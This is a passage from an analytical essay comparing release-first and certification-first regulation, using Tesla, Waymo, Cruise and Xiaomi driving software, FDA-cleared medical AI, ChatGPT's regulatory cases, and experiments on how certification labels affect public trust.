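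The short window may leave out the cases that matter most to safety. If the software does something alarming and the driver grabs the wheel, a crash six seconds later is attributed to the driver.

Drivers also introduce a selection effect, because they decide when to switch the software on. They may well turn it off in heavy rain or at a junction where it has frightened them before, and the miles they then drive themselves count towards the human record. Tesla's figure therefore reflects how the software performs where owners trust it and a person corrects it, rather than how it performs on its own.

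Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because NHTSA collects crash reports but not the distance driven. According to the letter, Tesla is also the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes as confidential. NHTSA treats the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a way to rank companies. They have served that purpose, since the agency has an open defect investigation into the software, but they can't confirm or refute a claim that the software is seven times safer.

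### Crashes of Tesla's robotaxis

Crash counts for Tesla's taxi service in Austin are more reliable, because companies must report crashes of self-driving cars under stricter rules. By mid-January 2026, the news site Electrek had counted 14 reported crashes since the launch in June 2025, over roughly 800,000 miles, nearly all driven with a Tesla employee in the car supervising. That is about 17 crashes per million miles.

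Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles through 2024, by IIHS's count, or 7.4 per million miles. The comparison favors Tesla more than it appears to, because Waymo had to report any contact during those years, while Tesla's service opened days after NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting. However, Tesla's mileage is Electrek's estimate, its service was new, and it had only 14 crashes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 29 per million miles.

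Since then Tesla has taken the monitors out of some cars and driven nearly 2 million miles without them, far too few to judge its rate of serious injuries. Human drivers in the parts of Austin where Waymo operates have 0.17 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, Tesla would need to drive about 18 million miles there without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. At the pace of its best week in October, that would take about eight months.

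### Why supervised and driverless miles don't compare

A crash in a supervised car means that two safeguards failed, the software and the driver. If the software makes a mistake every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash, and the driver misses one in 5,000 of those mistakes, the car crashes once every 5 million miles, about the rate Tesla reports. Without the driver, the same software would crash every 1,000 miles.

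The driver's attention also changes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that supervising a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Suppose the software in the example gets ten times better, but its drivers become so bored that they miss one mistake in 500. The car would still crash once every 5 million miles, and the crash record would not show that the software had improved or that its drivers had become less attentive.

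*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that self-driving test cars in San Francisco with a safety driver aboard crashed about as often as cars with ordinary human drivers, so supervision doesn't guarantee a good record.

Tesla's customers drive on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets. A Tesla using the software always has someone in it, while about half of the Waymos that crash are empty.

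A better test of supervised software would count all crashes, whether or not the software was on. Tesla could give a free three-month trial to randomly chosen owners, then compare their crashes per car with those of owners who didn't get one. The comparison would include crashes just after a driver takes over, miles on which drivers didn't trust the software, and any harm from inattention. The crash counts would have to come from police or insurance records, because Tesla may not receive data from a car whose transmitter was destroyed. Tesla has offered free trials before, so the cost would be small.

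### Recalls of medical AI

Medical devices have no equivalent of miles driven, because nobody reports how many scans a program has read. The best record is the list of recalls. A study by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized through November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls), followed by software that failed or responded late (44).

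About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. Part of the difference arises because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of early ones. But hospitals also take about a year to install a product and notice that it gives wrong answers, so the early recalls probably include faults that a trial on real patients would have found.

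Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their records before authorization. The 510(k) route generally doesn't require such a test. The researchers concluded that the FDA's process may miss early failures, and suggested that the agency require human testing or let clearances expire unless the maker supplies evidence.

Missing validation could plausibly lead to recalls, but the study can't show that it does. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch quickly, as the study suggests. But large companies also sell to more hospitals, and a fault is more likely to be found in a program that reads a million scans than in one that reads a thousand. Dividing recalls by the number of patients would separate the two explanations.

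Reports of individual harm are even sparser. A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, co-authored by Ariel Stern, found fewer than a thousand reports in the FDA's database of device problems for more than 800 AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. Most AI devices therefore have no reported problems, which could mean either that they are safe or that problems went unreported. The database is better suited to recording hardware failures, which people notice, than missed tumors that nobody traces back to the software.

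In February 2026, Reuters reported on a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker had added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injury before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100, and at least ten patients were hurt. The reports are unconfirmed, and the system may have been in wider use, so this is only a possible example of an update worsening a product's safety record.

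All of these devices had FDA authorization, so the figures cover only the certification-first strategy, mostly in its lightest form. No comparable list exists for software that never needed review, such as a note-taking program.

### Harm to chatbot users

For chatbots, the most informative numbers come from the developers. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. If the percentages haven't changed, the figures would now be 1.8 million and 840,000, because ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users.

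These figures measure how many people in distress use the product, not how many it harms, and the conversation may have helped some of them. OpenAI also tested its models on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated grading found that an updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, these percentages can't be multiplied by the number of users in crisis to estimate the number of bad answers.

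Even the estimates of distress are uncertain, because a small detection error can account for most of the measured rate of such a rare event. If the detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. Clinicians who judged the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so there was no firm standard for the automated grader to match.

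The data on harm, the numerator of any harm rate, are worse. The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news stories. Stanford University's AI Index used it to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But the list grows when journalists take an interest, families sue or more people use AI, as well as when products become more dangerous. It also misses harmful conversations that nobody else reads.

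The denominator of a harm rate depends on which unit a company picks. OpenAI gave its suicide figure as both 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. A company could lower its rate per message by getting people to chat more about recipes, without making anyone safer.

The hardest problem is estimating what would have happened without the chatbot. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or about 2,000 a week, even if the product had no effect. Many would have used it shortly before they died. Raising the risk by 1% would cause about 1,000 extra deaths a year, and lowering it by 1% would prevent as many. Neither effect would be visible in a list of incidents, although the first would produce heartbreaking individual cases.

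Experiments can detect such effects for milder outcomes. In a study published in March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the version of the chatbot and the kind of conversation, and had no group without a chatbot, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to it more.

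In 2025 the developers of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, reported a trial in which symptoms of depression fell by about half, on average, among users with that diagnosis, far more than among people on a waiting list. Staff read the conversations and stepped in more than two dozen times, some because a user seemed suicidal and some because the chatbot had given an unsuitable answer. About 100 people used it, so by the rule of three the trial couldn't have ruled out a disaster for one user in 35. The trial did count bad answers among a known number of users, and the companies that run general chatbots, with a billion users between them, have never published such a count.

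## How regulators responded to early release

Regulators rarely have a reliable estimate of how often a product causes harm when they act. They usually respond to a single crash or leak, and the response may apply only to the company responsible or to its whole industry. In the earlier example of a rival's accident, whether a careful firm benefited from its caution depended on which of these the regulator chose.

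Some legal scholars argue that early release can make the law give way instead. Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry described the idea in a 2017 article, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. A regulatory entrepreneur is a company whose business plan depends on changing the law. It works roughly like this:

1. The company launches in a legal grey area, or simply breaks a rule.
2. It grows quickly, before officials have decided what to do about it.
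3. When they try to restrict it, it asks its customers to complain.
4. Lawmakers legalize the product because a ban would anger too many voters.

Uber is the usual example of early release. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the growth of its fleet. Uber added a "de Blasio" mode to its app that showed customers how long they would wait under the limit, and the city soon dropped the plan. New York did cap ride-hailing cars in 2018, but by then Uber had had three more years to grow.

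If the thesis holds for AI, regulators should treat a popular product more gently than an obscure one after similar harm.

### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a General Motors company, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under a deployment permit from California. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission also allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Because it had these approvals, Cruise wasn't a pure case of public release first.

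On 2 October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crosswalk, and she fell in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and drove about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). The next day Cruise showed the department a video that ended at the first stop, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned this from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permit on 24 October. Its reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

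A law firm that Cruise hired later reported that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deal with prosecutors (Claims Journal, 2024).

The dates don't show whether the department suspended Cruise's permit because of the driving fault or the concealment. It didn't suspend the permit after seeing the first video, but the seconds missing from that video contained both the worst of the driving and the proof that Cruise had left something out.

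The fines, including a $1.5 million federal penalty and about $112,500 to the utilities commission, totaled roughly $2.1 million. That was tiny next to the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. The suspension, which had no end date, did more harm. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country within days and never again carried paying passengers without a driver. It also lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM blamed the closure on growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash may not be the only reason.

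Waymo kept its permits when the DMV suspended Cruise's. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's City Attorney used it to argue for limits on every robotaxi company (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The utilities commission did not reverse the expansion it had approved. It delayed Waymo's application to enter Los Angeles for a few weeks in early 2024, then granted it. Waymo therefore lost very little time, and Cruise, its nearest rival, disappeared from the market.

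This is close to the outcome in which the careful firm wins the market after a rival's accident. But both companies had the same kind of permit, so the permit can't be what set Waymo apart. The regulator could punish Cruise alone because Cruise had its own permit to suspend.

### China's rules after the Xiaomi crash

Xiaomi, a phone maker, began selling its first car, the SU7, in 2024. The car had a Level 2 system that could steer and change lanes on motorways. On 29 March 2025 an SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with the system on and alerted the driver two seconds before hitting a concrete barrier, according to SCMP's *China sets ‘critical’ rules to corral safe self-driving EVs*. A car travels about 64 metres in two seconds at that speed.

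China's industry ministry called in about 60 carmakers' representatives on 16 April, 18 days after the crash. It told them not to advertise their systems with terms such as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". Carmakers would also need approval before they tested features on customers' cars or sent software updates to cars already sold, according to *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group in Brussels.

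"Ban" is a strong word for what happened that day. The instructions came from meeting minutes that circulated online and that two people confirmed to reporters for Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025). Much of the policy was already under way, and the crash probably sped it up. The ministry had issued a notice on recalls and software updates in late February, a month before the crash. Tesla had also planned a limited trial of its software in China from 17 March to 16 April, but put it on hold several days before the crash.

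In September 2025 the ministry followed with a more formal step, publishing a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems that is intended to take effect in 2027. The standard would require new models to pass set tests before sale. If it takes effect as planned, China will have moved a whole class of products from public release first to certification first, about two years after the crash that drew attention to them.

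Xiaomi's own losses look small. In September 2025 it recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update because the motorway system might fail to recognize a hazard, or to warn the driver, in some unusual situations. Deliveries kept rising, from about 76,000 cars in the first quarter of 2025 to 81,000 in the second and 109,000 in the third. Xiaomi delivered more than 410,000 cars that year, beating its target.

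The second-quarter figure is weak evidence, since customers were waiting months for their cars and many had ordered before the crash. Orders for Xiaomi's second car, the YU7, are a better guide. Sales opened in late June, three months after the widely reported crash, and Xiaomi reported 289,000 orders in the first hour. Buyers frightened of the brand would not have ordered the car, though some would-be buyers may have stayed away.

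Xiaomi faced much the same restrictions as other carmakers. All of them had to change their advertising and slow their updates, including companies whose systems hadn't been involved in the crash. The rules did not favor companies that had been more careful, though few Chinese carmakers could have made a strong case for better treatment, because most were selling similar systems in a similar way.

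### The American investigation of Tesla

The main federal investigation of Tesla's supervised software concerns bad visibility. The software relies on cameras alone, and the cars are supposed to notice when glare, dust or fog blinds those cameras and then warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out how slowly the matter moved:

- On 28 November 2023 a car using the software was in a fatal crash.
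- On 27 June 2024 Tesla reported the crash to the agency. The next day it began work on an update to the system that detects poor visibility.
- On 17 October 2024 the agency opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars, prompted by four reported crashes.
- On 18 March 2026 it moved to an "engineering analysis". By then it had found nine crashes, including the fatal one.

In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software didn't warn the driver about the cameras until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. The agency still didn't know when Tesla had sent out the update or to which cars. It also suspected that gaps in Tesla's data labelling had kept it from learning of some crashes.

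This case does little to support learning from use. Road use exposed the fault, as the argument for early release predicts. But Tesla began correcting it seven months after someone had died, and said the correction would not have changed most of the crashes.

The analysis now covers 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, and the agency must complete it before it can seek a recall. Sriram and Shepardson reported a separate investigation that began in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because the software could break traffic rules at junctions, and it corrected them with an update.

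None of this has taken the software off the market, and the number of paying users grew by two thirds in the year to September 2026. A court has cost Tesla more than the regulators have. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older system. Tesla said it would appeal. If all 1.74 million users paid $99 a month, about six weeks of their payments would cover the verdict. It would take longer in practice because many users bought the software outright, but Tesla can still afford one such verdict as a cost of releasing early.

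Tesla's American rivals have paid almost nothing for these investigations.

### Tesla's approval in Europe

In Europe, Tesla had to follow the Article 39 route before any customer could use the same kind of software. RDW, the Dutch authority, spent more than 18 months on the review. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the review included more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of driving on tracks and public roads, and also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. RDW granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026 and then required Tesla to report on the system every month instead of every year.

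By June, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million km with the software, and RDW reported no relevant incidents. That is reassuring about common faults, but the distance is too short to learn much about deaths. If there are about five deaths per billion km on Dutch roads, human drivers would have caused roughly a tenth of a death over that distance.

RDW's own claims became more cautious over the same period. In April it said strict monitoring of drivers made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June it said the system was "at least as safe".

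#### What Tesla asked of the Dutch regulator

Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators, and its investigation found that Tesla repeatedly tried to scale back the review by the Dutch regulator, RDW, and partly succeeded in setting its terms (*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, Claims Journal, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, describes the exchanges. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether tests began that month. In April 2025 Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of work and withheld payment until it could see how many hours each person had worked. A week later someone at RDW invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort.

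RDW also offered to watch some tests remotely, after Tesla argued that its own reports should be enough. An RDW employee told Tesla that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" on software updates. That is worrying because a certificate covers updates less well than any other part of the product.

Five experts on regulating automated cars told Reuters that the exchanges raised doubts about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not affect its independence. Some of the contact surely is routine, but the emails show that RDW gave way to the manufacturer on how much scrutiny to apply, though not that it approved anything it had found unsafe.

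Waiting for certification cost Tesla more than the review fees, which made the bill a strange thing to dispute. At that rate, 18 months of review would cost about €1.3 million. If Tesla's 100,000 European users each paid €99 a month, the company would collect the full €365,000 in little more than a day.

Tesla also sent other countries its own safety research, which compared its professional test drivers using the software with ordinary owners driving without it. The test drivers had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted things like honking, hard braking and the use of indicators. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the method for Reuters all said that it gave no evidence for Tesla's central claim, that the software prevents fatal crashes. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) had reported similar criticism of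 figures that Tesla gave to the Swedish and Dutch regulators.

#### What the other countries changed

The Dutch approval allowed drivers to set the software to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, so they could set it to 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Within a week, ETSC also objected in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system went beyond even the forthcoming version of the United Nations rule for such systems.

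France, Germany and Sweden were among the countries with concerns, mostly about speed and about how closely the car watches its driver. Tesla gave way on several points, and Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, dates RDW's approval of the changes to 3 November:

| | Approved in April 2026 | After the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
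| Margin above the speed limit | Up to 50% | Up to 10%, back to zero at each start |
| Above 130 km/h | Hands off the wheel allowed | Hands on the wheel |
| Warnings to inattentive drivers | Later | Earlier |

Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* is the source for the details of the speed margin, the steering wheel and the warnings. It also reports that the European Commission wanted further technical changes before any EU-wide approval.

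The first regulator therefore missed or tolerated a setting that several others found unacceptable within months, which is a reason to consult more than one authority. The episode also shows how much bargaining power a regulator has when a product can't go on sale without its consent. American officials, by contrast, had been arguing with Tesla over the software's name for years.

The name change had one American parallel, in California, where the DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. A judge largely agreed in December 2025, and Tesla changed its marketing in early 2026 to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state.

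#### The vote

EU-wide approval of Tesla's self-driving technology needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The committee did not vote at two earlier meetings, and it postponed its next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

Tesla's chances of winning EU approval for its driver-assistance software have improved since the autumn. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October, after agreeing the 10% margin with the company (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). Finland recognized the Dutch approval on 11 November (Euronews, *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving cars ahead of EU vote*, 2026), and Italy has also recognized it. France, which had once said it would oppose the software, announced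 on 4 December that it would vote yes (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026).

Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands together have about half of the Union's population. The number of countries may be the harder condition to meet. Jakobi counts twelve that allow the software. If that count includes the Netherlands and all twelve vote in favour, adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14, one short of the 15 required. If the committee rejects the software, the existing national approvals lapse six months later.

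### Italy, the American states and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT without consulting any privacy regulator. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of age checks. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

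The block lasted four weeks. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with clearer privacy notices, a form for users to object to their data being used in training, and a question about age. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as many found ways around the block.

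In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. In the end, OpenAI lost four weeks of business in a small market, paid legal fees and made a few changes to its website.

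Google also ran into regulators, although it had released its chatbot after ChatGPT. In June 2023 it had to postpone Bard's launch in the European Union because the Irish regulator said it hadn't supplied enough information about privacy. Bard opened there in July, almost four months after its American launch. By then European regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT and knew what to ask other companies.

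The American cases are larger and still open. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

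The states will struggle to prove how much harm the chatbot caused, for the same reasons its harm rate is so uncertain. A claim about what OpenAI told customers is easier to prove. With cars, the Chinese ministry, the California DMV and several European governments likewise targeted the product's name or advertising. A company can change a name cheaply without changing the software.

Rival companies faced new rules before any verdict. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, demanded information from seven companies whose chatbots act as companions, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of such chatbots, including small companies that have never harmed anyone, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

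### Proposals to require testing before release

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government would be able to block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

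The plan would bring frontier AI closer to certification first, and it would go further than the rules for cars or medical devices by letting the government intervene before a product exists. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry's leading companies shaping its rules to suit themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached their present size without having to pass any such test, while later rivals would have to pay for it. Rogers' study of medical devices gives this objection some support. Lighter review brought in many new and inexperienced firms, so heavy review could be expected to keep such firms out.

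However, the waiting period would restrict the leading companies most. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a frontier model's short lead and let companies further behind catch up, so a firm trying to protect its position would be unlikely to choose it. The cost of assessments and evaluators, by contrast, would burden small companies more than large ones. Whether the plan would entrench its supporters therefore depends mostly on which companies the law treats as frontier developers. If it applied only to the few that can afford to train such models, the capture argument would be fairly weak.

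On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a voluntary agreement called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company that signs and then delays a model for testing could lose customers to one that didn't, a problem a law would solve.

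### Did a large user base protect the product?

The Cruise and Tesla cases seem at first to support the regulatory entrepreneurship thesis. Cruise had a few hundred cars and few loyal passengers, and California stopped it 22 days after the crash. Tesla's software had hundreds of thousands of users at the time of its fatal crash and was still on sale three years later.

The law explains much of the difference, though. California could suspend a robotaxi permit immediately, whereas NHTSA has to go through several stages before it can ask for a recall. Tesla's driver was also legally responsible for the car, while Cruise had no driver and had hidden information from the regulator. The California DMV dealt with both companies, and its case over Tesla's marketing took more than three years, but that case concerned Tesla's wording and had to go before a judge.

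Europe offers a better test because Tesla did ask its owners for help. In November 2025 it asked them to contact RDW about the approval schedule, with a decision due in February. RDW asked people to stop, saying their messages wasted its customer service's time and would not affect the schedule. The approval came in April, about two months late. Tesla kept announcing the dates it expected, and RDW kept responding in public. The owners' campaign doesn't seem to have sped up the approval.

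Private requests from Tesla's staff had more effect, but they influenced the procedure more than the outcome. Germany came out in favour after Tesla had agreed to the smaller speed margin and offered to change the name, and France announced its support after Tesla had made both changes. Popularity alone was not enough for Tesla to keep the old margin and name.

The Article 39 route best supports the thesis, because people start using the product before the Union has voted. More than 100,000 Europeans had the software by October, and Italy has since added more. A vote against it on 15 December would take away something these people use and pay for, which is politically harder than refusing something nobody has. Regulators created this group of users through a route meant to keep regulators in control. The rules allow the Commission to cap the number of cars under a full approval, and a similar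 cap during the provisional period would have kept the group smaller.

Chinese carmakers had even more users, since most new cars in China came with Level 2 systems. The ministry restricted advertising and updates but didn't stop sales. That fits the idea that a product can become too common to ban, although officials who don't face elections have less reason to fear angry customers. In Italy, a very popular chatbot was unavailable for four weeks and then came back almost unchanged. Italy's deputy prime minister had criticized the block as disproportionate, so the chatbot's popularity may have helped.

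Popularity can also attract regulators, a drawback the thesis tends to leave out. A product with over a billion users will have more victims, or apparent victims, than one with 10,000, even if it is equally safe, and most state attorneys general are elected. ChatGPT's size probably made it a more attractive target.

### Who paid

| Case | From the harm to the first official action | What the releasing company paid | What its rivals paid |
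| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise | 22 days | Its permits, and in the end its business | A few weeks' delay for Waymo |
| Xiaomi | 18 days | A recall by software update | The same limits on names and updates |
| Tesla, United States | About 11 months after the fatal crash | Investigations, with no recall yet for poor visibility | Almost nothing |
| ChatGPT, Italy | 10 days | Four weeks offline | A later European launch for Google's Bard |
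| ChatGPT, American states | Unclear, because the suits combine many cases | Not yet known | New rules for companion chatbots |

These cases are famous because a regulator acted. The table leaves out products released early without trouble, such as software that writes doctors' notes, so it can show who tends to bear the consequences of a backlash but not how likely early release is to cause one.

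Regulators could take an individual permit away from one company without restricting the others. Cruise is the clear example, and Tesla's California case was similar because Tesla needed a licence to sell cars there. Where products went on sale under general rules, regulators mostly responded with more general rules, as China did for driving software and California did for chatbots. Italy is an exception because its privacy law let the authority order one company to stop without having licensed it first. Even there, Google ended up answering questions raised by OpenAI's release.

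This gives careful companies a selfish reason to want permits, because a permit system makes a rival's accident less likely to hurt them. Ford's Article 39 approval, for example, would stand whatever the committee decides about Tesla. Xiaomi's competitors had no comparable approval to show when the ministry called them in.

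## Trust: experiments with certificates and surveys of the public

An approval protects a careful company only if customers notice it and care about it. Researchers have looked for that effect in stated trust (how much people say they trust a system), willingness to use (whether they say they would use it), and actual use. These can differ. For example, someone may tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable and still ask one about a rash.

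Most experiments with certificates measure only stated trust and willingness, because the products in them are imaginary.

### Labels on imaginary products

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate AI systems from 0 to 100. Each person picked one low-stakes system, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes system, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. After rating both, they learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment. They then rated the same two systems again, assuming both had earned the label.

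| Average rating out of 100 | Without the label | With the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The certification label raised trust most where trust was lowest. But people still trusted a certified high-stakes system less than an uncertified low-stakes one, so what the system was used for affected trust more than the certificate did.

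The study had no control group. People who rate something, read about a trust label and then rate the same thing again can easily guess which way their answers should move. Some of the nine points probably come from that.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, in which nobody rated the same system both with and without a label. In the largest, on a sample chosen to represent the British population, a label raised trust by 0.8 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. It raised intention to use the system by about 0.55 points for music recommendations and 0.7 for job applications, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. In the second experiment, which recruited mostly young Germans through social media, the same kind of label raised intention by more than two points. I would rely on the smaller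 estimates from the British sample.

Even that may be too high, because the researchers told the comparison group that its system "has not received a certification label". Companies don't tell buyers which certifications their products lack. A driver who buys Tesla's software in Texas, for example, sees no notice that Europe would have required approval.

De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less. A rival's certificate could therefore hurt a product released early, even if nothing had gone wrong with it. But this effect depends on buyers comparing the two, and a Tesla owner deciding on a subscription has only one product to choose from.

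Other experiments found that seals had little or no effect on trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals for mathematically verified systems, although they understood those the least.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tried to get closer to actual behavior by asking 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and decide how much of it an online bank's adviser could invest. Some had an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Others had one with a certificate from TÜV, the German inspection body best known for testing cars, or one with a mathematical proof that it followed the client's wishes. The rest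 had a human adviser.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,700 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 |
| AI, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,700 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof changed trust, and the differences in money between the three AI advisers could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to settle the question about money. Individual answers typically varied by about €31,000, so reliably detecting a gap of €4,300 would take roughly 800 people per group, and each group had about 130.

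The results differ partly because the studies described their certificates differently. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which is true of most certificates but gives people little reason to trust the product more. The large effects therefore come partly from certificates that offer strong assurance. The results also depend on who issues the certificate, as Wischnewski and colleagues found, and on whether participants can see the certified and uncertified versions side by side.

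The wording of a label seems to matter less. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) tested the two descriptions of AI in cars with 478 people. "Trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and a little more human, but did not change how people judged particular driving scenarios.

### What FDA approval adds

The most useful experiment for medical AI varied FDA approval alongside other reasons to trust a system. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs. The experiment randomized the features of each visit, so the effect of a feature is the difference in how often people chose visits with and without it.

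| Feature | Added chance of choosing the visit (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 |
| A clinician is present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data that represent the American population | 11.9 |
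| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | 11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | 7.8 |

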